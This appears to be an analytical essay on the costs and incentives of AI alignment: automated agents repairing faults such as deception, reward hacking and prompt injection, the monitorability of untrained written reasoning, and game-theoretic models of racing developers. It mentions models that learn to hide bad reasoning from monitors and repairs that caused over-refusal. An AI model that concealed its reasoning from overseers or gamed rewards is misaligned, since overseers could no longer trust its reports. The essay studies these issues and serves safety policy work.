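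Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its commercial models, according to Dubiński and colleagues. Customers are very unlikely to have asked for this technique, so its use supports the idea that developers adopt techniques voluntarily when the alignment tax is low. But it also suggests that a developer can adopt a technique because the tax is low and the resulting models pass the usual tests, even though those models still have hidden misalignment.

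### What automated researchers could repair

AI systems can now do some alignment research themselves, which could greatly reduce the development tax. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery, jailbreaks and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, proposing training methods and trying each method for about half an hour on one chip. On all ten faults, the agents' top method improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents had never seen.

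An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers in the study. Running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips they used for training. Their best method overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. That comparison favours the agents, because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to propose an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing the results.

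The repairs still reduced performance on other tasks. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that significantly lowered a model's scores for general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. Knowledge scores held steady or rose for eight of the ten faults, but scores for following instructions fell for all ten. They fell by 9.5 to 12 points for deception, jailbreaks, privacy, hallucination (making things up) and prompt injection, in which a model obeys commands hidden in material it reads. The repair for reward hacking also lowered mathematics scores by 10 points.

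Methods with losses this large could pass because the check was imprecise. The test of instruction-following had only 200 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if the whole range around its score lay below the original model's range, so they could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Any one of these drops might be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for all ten scores falling. The probability of that would be about 1 in 1,000 if each score were equally likely to rise or fall. The real probability is somewhat higher, because some of the repairs started from the same model.

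These models had only 2 to 7 billion weights, and the tax may be lower for larger ones if the pattern Anthropic reported in 2022 still holds. Chen and colleagues also ran twelve agents for a week on each of two larger models, with 32 billion and 72 billion weights. The agents had to reduce ten faults at once without making the model refuse more harmless requests. Each agent had eight chips, so each run used about 16,000 hours of chip time, much more than development took for the small models.

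On the 32-billion-weight model, the best accepted version scored 21.6 on a scale where 100 means every fault is gone. Another version scored 48.0, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. Over-refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections. The agents therefore found much larger safety gains, but only by making the model less helpful.

Chen and colleagues also tried the method on an early version of a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.8, before it had received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, chose the training examples. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, it raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. If this result holds up, known faults that are easy to measure could soon take days to repair instead of months. But two of the three researchers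 work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and the score covers only the ten faults the training targeted.

The repairs also depended on having several tests for each fault. When agents optimized for a single test of prompt injection, their winning method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on it, but only 2% of the gap on another test, and it made the model worse on a third. A developer that used only the first test would have adopted a repair that hardly worked elsewhere.

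### Leaving written reasoning untrained

Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if that reasoning reflects what the model is doing. If the developer penalises suspicious reasoning during training, the model may learn to leave it out and still behave badly. Current practice is therefore to avoid training written reasoning directly, as Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) note in *Monitorability Is Trainable*.

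A developer that doesn't train the reasoning gives up whatever it could have gained by doing so. For instance, it could have rewarded shorter reasoning, which saves computing on every answer. We don't have a measured figure for that saving, but if it were, hypothetically, 30% for an average answer, a developer that left the reasoning alone would use 43% more computing than a rival that shortened it, which would be a heavy performance tax.

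The cost could also rise suddenly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that some model designs reason in streams of numbers instead of words, which limits how much of the reasoning people can see. If one of these designs became much more capable than models that reason in words, a developer that insisted on readable reasoning might have to sell a worse product.

Anwar and colleagues propose training a model with a reward for written reasoning that contains more information about its final output. In three models whose reasoning had become less useful to a monitor, this training restored most or all of the lost usefulness. A developer would have to pay for the extra training, but might then be able to shorten the reasoning without making it useless to monitors.

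### Techniques that pay for themselves

An alignment windfall is a technique that improves alignment and also pays for itself commercially, usually within a year. For such a technique, G alone exceeds C in the adoption condition, so a developer would adopt it even if its leaders ignored the danger.

The usual example of an alignment technique with commercial benefits is training on human feedback, which made models safer and much easier to sell. Interpretability tools, which show how a model reaches its outputs, can help engineers find ordinary bugs as well as hidden goals. Factored cognition divides a hard question into small steps that people can check. Elicit, an AI research assistant, works this way. Its users risk their reputations on the answers, so they are paying partly for the ability to check each step.

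Companies can adopt only the windfalls they know about. A start-up that plans a month or two ahead may never try a method that takes a year to show a benefit. A company that does find a windfall has a reason to keep it secret from its rivals, who then keep using less aligned systems.

AE Studio's *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* compares alignment to solar power, whose price fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30 after sustained investment. It also lists ten papers as evidence that safety techniques can improve performance. One of them describes Aligner, a method in which a small model corrects a larger model's answers, making them more helpful as well as more honest and less harmful.

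Other items on the list are weaker evidence. In one paper, a model checks its own reasoning and gets more mathematics and common-sense questions right. In another, a model combines and refines several draft answers and plans better. Customers would like both improvements, but as AE Studio describes the papers, neither shows that the model became less likely to deceive anyone or pursue the wrong goals.

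The list also includes a 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues on averaging a model's weights from before and after training on human feedback. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues found that this training had worsened the model's translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Averaging the weights was the best remedy they tested, but a slight loss remained.

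Step-KTO, another technique on the list, improves a model's mathematics by giving it feedback on whether each step of its reasoning is correct. To use it, a developer would have to train the model's written reasoning directly, which could make that reasoning less useful for monitoring. Whether the technique counts as a windfall depends on how much that loss matters.

AE Studio was asking for government money for alignment research, so it had an interest in presenting alignment as profitable. It conceded that not every technique recovers its cost and that techniques like these are very unlikely to be enough to align AI far more capable than people. Training on human feedback remains the strongest evidence for its case, because nearly all the major developers use it and would struggle to compete without it.

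### What the measurements leave out

All these figures are for known techniques, tested on existing models against faults that researchers know how to measure. More capable models will eventually need different techniques, as Leike warned, and nobody knows what those will cost.

Alignment research includes many tasks that are hard to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated researchers could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. A developer might then spend very little on a technique and wrongly believe that its system was safe. In the adoption condition, both the cost, C, and the real fall in risk, Δp, would be small.

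Waiting may be the most expensive safety measure. Chen and colleagues point out that some faults may appear only when an agent works for days, so researchers couldn't test hundreds of repairs in half an hour each. In the previous section's invented example, a developer lost $10 million for each day of delay and spent $6 billion running the model over its lifetime. A 180-day delay would cost that developer $1.8 billion, as much as a 30% performance tax. Benchmark scores don't measure losses from delay, such as the weeks of training that OpenAI gave up in 2026.

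| Technique | Cost | Who measured it | Do developers use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback (InstructGPT) | Performance: small losses on some tests. Development: roughly 5–20% of GPT-3's cost. Time: nine months | OpenAI; the development figure is Leike's guess | Yes, nearly all major developers |
| Training a reasoning model on short refusals | Performance: 31 points of reasoning accuracy. Development: 10 minutes on eight chips | Huang and colleagues | Not known in this form |
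| Safety training that protects reasoning | Performance: under 1 point on average for the 7-billion-weight model, but many more false refusals | Sun and colleagues | Not known |
| Inoculation prompting | Performance: no significant loss on two tests. Development: one added instruction | *Inoculation Prompting* | Yes, Anthropic, according to Dubiński and colleagues |
| Repairs by automated researchers | Performance: 9.5–12 points of instruction-following for five of ten faults. Development: up to about $960 per fault, plus chips. Time: up to two days | Chen and colleagues | Experimental |
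| Leaving written reasoning untrained | Performance: savings and designs given up, amount unknown | Not measured | Yes, as current practice, according to Anwar and colleagues |

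## When a rival can cause the same catastrophe

The third premise, that a developer reduces its losses by adopting a technique itself, is weaker if a rival's system could destroy the developer anyway. Airlines have a similar problem, because an airline that searches every bag it checks in can still lose a plane to a bag that another airline failed to search. The bomb that destroyed a Pan Am flight over Scotland in 1988 came from a connecting airline with looser security, according to Wharton Magazine's *At Risk*.

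### What a precaution is worth when others take none

Heal and Kunreuther (2002), in *You Only Die Once*, modelled risks of this kind. A bomb destroys one plane, but a virus that enters a network through one computer can damage all of them. An AI catastrophe would be more like the virus. In the network version of the model, a precaution is worth

p × L × (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × …

to the party that takes it. Here p is the probability of disaster that the precaution removes, L is that party's loss, and each q is the probability that a particular unprotected rival causes the disaster. The rivals' terms are there because a company can be destroyed only once. If a rival destroys it anyway, its own precaution saved nothing.

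A technique that cut the trillion-dollar company's own risk by half a percentage point was worth $5 billion to it. Suppose the company has two rivals, each with a 1% chance of causing the same catastrophe. The chance that neither does is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98%, so the technique is still worth $4.9 billion. If each rival has a 40% chance, the technique keeps only 36% of its value (0.6 × 0.6), or $1.8 billion.

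Rivals therefore greatly reduce the value of a company's safety technique only when they are very dangerous. Shah's rough estimate in 2019 implied about a 10% chance of extinction from misaligned AI across the whole field. If a company's rivals together pose no more risk than that, its technique keeps at least 90% of its value. A hundred rivals that each posed a 1% risk would leave the technique with 37% of its value, but only a few companies train the most capable systems.

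This calculation assumes that the companies' failures are independent. If the companies all train their systems in similar ways, every system could have the same hidden fault. A company that removed the fault from its own system would then gain very little protection, even if the fault had only a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, because its rivals' systems would still fail in the circumstances where its own would have failed.

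A shared risk also gives a company a reason to help its rivals. Cutting a rival's risk by half a percentage point protects the company about as much as cutting its own risk by the same amount, so giving away a technique it has already paid for could be worth billions to it. The company would have to weigh that benefit against any customers the technique helped the rival win.

When the risks are large, each company's decision can depend on what it expects the other to do. Suppose two companies each have $1 trillion at stake and an independent 40% chance of causing a catastrophe that destroys both, and a technique that removes a company's own risk costs $300 billion. The technique is worth $400 billion to a company whose rival has adopted it, but only $240 billion if the rival hasn't. Each company therefore does best by doing what the other does, so they could both end up without the technique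 even though both would be better off if they adopted it. If the risk is 1%, the technique is worth $10 billion when the rival has adopted it and $9.9 billion when it hasn't, so the rival's decision hardly matters.

One participant can sometimes change everyone's decision. In an example by Heal and Kunreuther, two computers each have a 10% chance of starting an infection, a third has a 50% chance, and an infection costs every owner $1,000. Protection is worth $45 to each owner of a safer computer when nobody else has it, and $90 once the third owner has it. If protection costs $85, they buy it only after the third owner does. For AI, this suggests that persuading or compelling the most dangerous developer to adopt safety techniques could lead the others to adopt them voluntarily.

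### How the catastrophe cancels out of a race

In a race, a company also has to decide when to release its system, and taking extra care may let a rival release first. Tan models this decision for two players, which he treats as states. The first to deploy human-level AI is the leader and the other is the follower. Their expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

follower: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

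V is the value of the AI if it is aligned, π is the probability that it is, and S is the follower's share of the value. D is the loss each player suffers in a catastrophe, and I is the amount the leader invests.

As an invented example, let V be $500 billion, π 90%, D $9 trillion and I $90 billion, and suppose the follower earns nothing. The leader expects to gain $450 billion from success, lose $900 billion from catastrophe and invest $90 billion, for a net loss of $540 billion. The follower expects to lose $900 billion. Each player would therefore rather lead, even though both would be better off if nobody deployed.

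Doubling the cost of the catastrophe doesn't change this choice. The leader now expects to lose $1,440 billion and the follower $1,800 billion, so leading is still better by $360 billion. The term (1 − π) × D is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels when a player compares them.

In this example, a player prefers leading to following once the AI is worth more than $100 billion. But deployment is profitable for the leader only above $1.1 trillion, and good for the two players together only above $2.1 trillion. Tan calls the range from $100 billion to $1.1 trillion the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse. He also predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. Shah, by contrast, expects early failures to make developers more careful.

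The catastrophe cancels out of the choice between leading and following, but it still affects how safe the leader wants its system to be. A technique that raised π from 90% to 91% without any delay would be worth $95 billion to the leader (1% of V + D). If the same technique took so long that the rival deployed first, the developer would lose its $360 billion advantage, and everyone would have to live with the rival's system. So even in this race, a developer has good reason to pay for alignment techniques that don't make it lose the lead.

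### What happens when the assumptions change

Tan's result depends on the follower getting almost nothing. If the follower gets 40% of the value, the AI has to be worth $500 billion rather than $100 billion before a player prefers to lead. If they split the value equally, nobody wants to lead, because the leader pays for the investment and gets no more than the follower.

The result also assumes that the danger is the same whoever deploys. If the rival's system had a 95% chance of being aligned, the follower would expect to lose $450 billion, less than the leader's $540 billion, so the player would hold back. The player would also hold back if both rivals were equally careful but the delay gave the other time to raise its system's chance of being aligned from 90% to 95%.

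If the rival's chance is only 80%, the follower expects to lose $1.8 trillion, and the advantage of leading grows by $900 billion. Tan calls this extra $900 billion the "saviour premium". It increases with the cost of the catastrophe, so players have more reason to hurry the more they worry about a careless rival.

A further assumption is that the rival will certainly deploy. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that it will if the first player holds back. Waiting then costs the first player $450 billion on average, which is less than leading would cost, so it waits. With these numbers, leading is better only if the rival's chance of deploying is above 60%. If the catastrophe costs twice as much, that threshold rises to 80%. So a worse catastrophe does discourage deployment if the players are unsure whether their rival will deploy.

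### Liability and a shared prize

One of Tan's remedies is to penalize only the leader, so that the penalty no longer cancels out. He calculates that the right penalty is twice what the catastrophe costs each player, or $18 trillion in the example. This raises the point at which a player prefers to lead from $100 billion to $2.1 trillion, which is also the point at which deployment becomes good for both players. The leader would have to pay before deploying.

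Tan concedes that nobody could pay so much, but argues that a smaller deposit would still help. A $900 billion deposit would raise the point from $100 billion to $200 billion. In his formula, the leader loses the deposit only if its system turns out to be misaligned, but in his description it loses the deposit for any release without an independent safety certificate. A penalty that is sure to apply could be a tenth the size of one with a 10% chance of applying, so $1.8 trillion would be enough in the example. Few companies could pay even that, and no regulator can collect it from a state. A government could collect smaller deposits from companies in its own country.

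The other remedy is to share the prize, for example through a windfall clause, an agreement to redistribute very large profits from AI. In this example, the follower would need about 48% of the value to eliminate the suicide region. Tan also considers letting rivals monitor each other, which can allow a leader to take its time if its rival is far behind but might prompt a player to rush out an unsafe system if its rival is about to deploy. He therefore recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize.

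### When danger makes restraint stable

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that a large enough danger can make restraint stable. In their model, two countries choose at the same moment between a normal pace and an accelerated one that pays less attention to risk. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost, c. A country that accelerates while the other doesn't gains

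(0.5 − x) × (A − B)

before counting that cost. A is the value of finishing first, B is the value of finishing second, and x is the slower country's chance of finishing first.

If A is $100 billion, B is $20 billion and x is 25%, the gain is $20 billion. With a shared cost of $10 billion, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither did. With a shared cost of $30 billion, a country would lose $10 billion by accelerating while its rival kept to the normal pace, so both can hold back without either being tempted to accelerate.

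Mutual acceleration is also stable, however large the shared cost. Once one country accelerates, both bear the $30 billion cost whether or not the other follows, and a country that stays slower also gives up $20 billion because it is less likely to win. The shared cost therefore cancels out of the decision, as in Tan's model, but only for a country that expects its rival to accelerate.

That result assumes that the second country to accelerate adds no danger of its own. If it added more than $20 billion to each country's expected loss, holding back would be better even against a rival that had accelerated. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing this assumption would change the game. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly call a race between states to build superintelligence a trust dilemma and conclude that cooperation is the better strategy.

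### Companies that can watch each other

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time. A safety threshold, representing progress in alignment research and in institutions, rises at a fixed rate slower than the companies' top speed. There is no danger while both companies' capabilities stay at or below the threshold. If either company goes above it, a disaster could end both companies' profits at any moment. The companies can race at full speed or stay level with the threshold.

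Suppose that going at full speed raises a company's own profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, and that the threshold rises at half that speed. If both companies race, their profits grow by 10% a year, compared with 5% if both pace themselves. In the simplest version, where the risk above the threshold is constant, the outcome depends on its size:

| Yearly risk of disaster above the threshold | What the companies do |
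|---|---|
| Below 5% | They race, and can't sustain permanent pacing |
| 5% to 10% | Either racing or pacing is stable, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 10% | Pacing is stable, and racing at every stage is not |

Above 10%, a leading company gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because the short period of safety is worth more than the part of its lead it loses.

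When the yearly risk of disaster is below 5%, racing earns both companies more on average than if both held back, so they would race even if they trusted each other completely. A risk of 4% a year adds up to about a one-in-three chance of disaster over ten years, which society would hardly accept. But Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' lost profits, and they note that companies that cared about other people's losses would find it easier to hold back.

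Alignment research can make restraint more likely. If the threshold rose at three-quarters of the companies' top speed, the two cutoffs would fall to 2.5% and 5%, because a company that kept pace with the threshold would give up less growth.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that see a rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, some time after developing it. A company could then race unseen and build a lead before its rival responded. If the companies discount future profits at 15% a year and the risk is 5.5%, their formula implies that restraint can last only if the delay is no longer than about a year. With a 7% risk, restraint can last even if the delay is nearly five years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR's, could shorten the delay. At risks below 5%, openness wouldn't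 help, because the companies prefer to race anyway.

### Why the three models disagree

The models differ mainly in whether one player's restraint can affect what the other does. Tan assumes the rival accelerates and ends the game at the first deployment, so restraint achieves nothing. Abraham and colleagues let both countries choose before either has accelerated. Tan replies that their model describes the time before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way.

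The race in Fudenberg and Koh's model is also under way, but it has no finish line. A company that slows down can see whether its rival does the same and speed up again if it doesn't. This fits Shah's view that each side's systems would keep improving, and it seems to describe companies that release one model after another better than Tan's model does. Tan's model would fit better if a single system could give its owner a permanent advantage over everyone else.

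None of the three models shows how real companies would respond. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates that rivals would slow down only partially if one company held back, but that is also a model's prediction.

### "If we stop, someone less careful will do it"

The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sums up the usual case for racing as "if we don't build it, then they will". Fudenberg and Koh attribute versions of this argument to the investor Marc Andreessen, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen.

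A stronger version adds that the rival would be less careful. Tan finds it in the reasons AI company leaders have given for competing. According to Tan, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that being at the frontier lets his company influence the industry's safety standards. Elon Musk presented his company xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google, and Altman presented American-led AI as a hedge against authoritarian governments.

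Whether the argument is sound depends on what the rival would do. Suppose a company's system has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 4% chance. If the rival would certainly take the company's place if it stopped, the company halves the risk by going ahead. But if the chance of that is only 40%, stopping leaves a risk of 1.6%, which is lower than the 2% risk of going ahead.

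Perhaps more often, the rival will release its system whether or not the company stops. The total risk is then 4% if the company stops and 5.9% if it continues, so being the more careful of the two doesn't justify adding a second dangerous system. Continuing could still be right if the company's presence makes the rival safer, as in the argument about industry standards. If the company's presence cuts the rival's risk from 4% to 1.5%, the total falls to 3.5%. If it makes the rival hurry instead, the total rises above 5.9%.

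The companies are also poor judges of who is more careful. Three companies can each believe that the other two are more dangerous. At most one can be right, but the belief gives all three a reason to race. Outside evaluators could test these beliefs by comparing the companies' systems and safety practices.

Even when the argument is sound, it only shows that a company shouldn't stop alone. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Amodei called for slowing frontier AI development, and that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, soon supported him. Their position is consistent with having refused to slow down while rivals carried on.

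The argument is also much weaker as a reason not to adopt an alignment technique than as a reason not to stop. A company that spends 5% more on monitoring, or adds an instruction during training, is still competing. To use the argument, it would have to show that the technique would lose it enough customers or time for a less careful rival to take its place.

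## The reward for arriving first

For a company in a race, being first may be worth more than the direct cost of a delay. This reward for speed is a separate problem from the shared danger. If customers picked their AI supplier by lottery, a company would win no customers by being faster, but it would still ignore the losses it imposes on its rivals. A large enough prize could also tempt a company to hurry even if it bore the whole loss from its own system.

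### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of teams racing to complete the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so every precaution slows the team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

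A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are competing, μ and e are both 1, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning and nothing goes wrong, so each expects 0.5. But a team that lowers its safety to 0.9 wins 59.5% of the time, and its AI works 90% of the time, so it expects about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive. They stop lowering their safety when both reach 0.5. A team that went down to 0.4 would win more often, but it would expect only 0.238 instead of 0.25, because its AI would fail more often. The teams end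 up with a 50% chance of disaster and half the expected payoff that complete safety would have given them.

With n teams, the level at which they stop is

s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Four teams would stop at 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. Two teams that considered a rival's success only half as bad as a disaster would choose complete safety. So would two teams whose capabilities varied twice as much (μ = 2), because cutting corners would then decide the race less often.

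If e is 0, the teams choose complete safety no matter how many there are, so all of the danger in this model comes from the prize. The teams know they would lose everything in a disaster and fully account for that loss, but in the example they still accept a 50% risk of disaster.

Sharing the prize reduces the danger for the same reason. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, apply a windfall clause to this race, so that the winner gives a share τ of its profits to good causes. If the teams consider such a donation d times as bad as a disaster, enmity falls from e to

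e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ × d)

If the winner in the two-team example gives away half its profits and d is 0.2, enmity falls from 1 to 0.56. The teams then stop at a safety level of 0.9, and the chance of disaster drops from 50% to 10%. Bova and colleagues find that companies gain most from an agreement to give away profits when the race is most dangerous. They suggest the agreement should take effect only if every competitor signs. They acknowledge that the winner might become powerful enough to break its promise.

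### What the teams know about each other

Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If each of the two teams in the example learns its own capability, or both teams' capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety more if it is weaker. If both teams know who is ahead, a leader with a narrow lead has to cut safety deeply to keep it. With a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of only 0.2, because at any higher level the other team could overtake it and still have some chance of success.

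Openness had the opposite effect in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where companies can respond to each other. Armstrong and colleagues instead assume that teams choose only once and that even the smallest lead guarantees a win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models races between states, finds that states may compete less if they learn they are far apart, but may cut more corners if they learn they are close.

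An experiment gives some support to the idea that falling behind makes players reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that a player's position in the race, the opponent's behaviour and the first round all mattered. But the researchers had not planned these analyses. Unsafe choices also put only the player who made them at risk, so the experiment can't show how people behave when a disaster would hurt everyone.

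### How much danger a month's delay must remove

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's AI is dangerous, and the only drawback of safety work is that it slows development. Gan drops both assumptions. Three companies each divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research, and research that makes their AI more capable. Gan's model covers the period from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Danger rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge builds up. A slower company reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but spends longer at that level. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three.

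Slowing down can make a catastrophe less likely, so the catastrophe affects a company's decision, whereas in Tan's model it cancels out. A company accepts another month of delay if that removes enough danger. Removing 1% here means a relative increase of about 1% in the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, for example from 50% to 50.5%.

Under a common rule, all three companies wait a month together, so none falls behind the others. Each company's only loss comes from receiving its money a month later, which Gan assumes reduces the money's value by 0.25%. The wait is therefore worthwhile if it removes at least 0.25% of danger.

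A company that waits alone gives up the same 0.25% but removes only its own third of the danger that all three would remove by waiting together. It therefore waits only if a month's delay by all three would remove at least 0.75%.

The prize for speed raises this amount much further. In Gan's model a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. A company that waits a month alone loses 2.5% of its expected payoff because it is less likely to win the prize, so waiting costs it 2.75% in total. Since its delay still removes only a third of the danger, it needs three times that amount, or about 8.3%. In symbols, the required amounts are

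common rule: r

separate companies, no prize for speed: N × r

race: N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of companies, and r is the monthly cost of waiting for money (0.25%). κ is how much a month's lead improves the odds (7.5%), and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value (one half).

The table shows what happens in each case. One case is a race in which each company counts all the danger its research adds, including the danger to its rivals. The 37 months in that row come from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates.

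| Situation | Danger a month must remove | Computing used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race in which each company counts all the danger it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Separate companies, no prize for speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

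### Why the prize explains 91% of the gap or 39%

A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, or 69 percentage points. Removing the prize for speed lowers it from 75% to 12%, or 63 points, which is 91% of the common rule's effect. But if each company first takes into account all the danger it adds, the chance falls to 33%. Removing the prize then lowers it to 6%, which is only 27 points, or 39% of the common rule's effect.

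The answers differ because the two effects multiply each other. The prize means a developer loses something by waiting, and because the danger is shared, a month's delay must remove three times as much of it to be worth that loss. Removing either effect makes the other much smaller, so whichever is removed first accounts for most of the change. Gan's average over the two orders is 65%.

These numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies use half their computing for capability research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. The model therefore can't show that the prize is large, but it does show that if companies raced this fast despite this much danger, impatience and shared losses would be too weak to explain it.

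The prize explains less of the gap when the danger is smaller. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the prize accounts for 69% or 20% of the gap, depending on the order, and 44% on average. At 25%, making each company count all the danger it adds would slow the race more than removing the prize would. If the chance is below about 11.8%, companies would go at least as fast as Gan assumes even without a prize. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%, which are below that threshold, though the chance during a full-speed race should be higher than such general estimates.

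Gan fixes safety research at 5% of computing, so the companies can't respond to the danger by doing more safety research. The model also leaves out everyone else's losses and customers' gains from better AI. The common rule therefore sets the shared speed that is best for the companies, which might be too fast or too slow for society.

### One company's restraint

If one company slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their capability research from 50% of computing to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is roughly a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. If the company cuts its own capability research only to 10% of computing, the chance falls to 68%.

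A smaller step might not make rivals slow down. In Gan's model, where N is the number of companies, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing too if the prize is more than N × (N − 2) times what each company keeps no matter who wins, and by speeding up if it is less. With two companies the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows. With three companies it is 3, and Gan assumes the prize is exactly 3 times what each company keeps, so a small slowdown leaves the rivals' speed unchanged.

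Short delays also only slightly reduce a company's chance of winning. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks in 2026, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. In Gan's contest, a company that arrived six weeks behind two rivals that had tied would have a 31% chance of the prize instead of 33%.

### Safety research and the White House Accord

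Better safety research lowers the danger, but in Gan's model companies use part of the improvement to go faster. If safety research became 25% more productive and nobody changed speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But racing companies would raise capability research from 50% of computing to 61%, so the chance would fall only to 66%. Similarly, Fudenberg and Koh find that when danger rises in proportion to how far the companies are above the safety threshold, racing can remain stable even if safety advances almost as fast as the companies' top speed.

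On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the US president. Each company committed to internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, a team that checks whether the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, so it is not a mandate, though its text leaves open the possibility that laws will later require the same steps. It doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

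Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from speeding up. Companies wouldn't keep a voluntary promise about speed either, since each would do better by breaking it. An agreement among companies on speed might also raise questions under competition law, which is a reason for a government to set the rule.

The accord might still reduce the danger if the audits led companies to do more safety work. If all three companies in the model raised safety research from 5% of computing to 25%, they would also race harder, but the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall less if one company almost stopped its capability research. With the same safety research and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%. However, the accord doesn't require this increase in safety research, and the model can't predict whether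 audits would lead to it.

Gan finds one other way to slow the race to its pace under the common rule, which is for every company to publish its capability findings immediately. No company could then get ahead, and each company's research would bring the danger closer for itself as much as for everyone else. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can use whatever they publish.

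### More companies in the race

More competitors make Gan's race more dangerous. The chance of catastrophe is 53% when two companies race, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread across more companies, each puts a larger fraction of its own into speed. If there are enough companies, they keep racing even though they expect human-level AI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda's reason, much like Tan's, is that staying out wouldn't spare a company the catastrophe, so it might as well race "and hope to be the one that wins" (UChicago Harris, 2026).

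Giving each company more resources always speeds up the race. It also makes the race more dangerous if there are more companies than that number, but can make it safer if there are fewer, because they can do more safety work while also developing faster. Dziuda therefore suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A public project that put safety first could also help, partly by encouraging private companies to be more careful.

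Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about what one company's restraint can achieve. If a company credibly commits to slower and safer development, they expect its rivals to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Rivals have no reason to slow down if they expect the company to speed up again, but a law can make every company's commitment credible at once.

### When safety wins customers and staff

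In all three models, more safety means less speed, but a careful company might attract customers and employees whom its rivals can't. Suppose that in the two-team example each precaution brought in enough business and talent to recover half the speed lost by taking it. Skipping a precaution would then gain a team only half as much speed, and both teams would choose complete safety.

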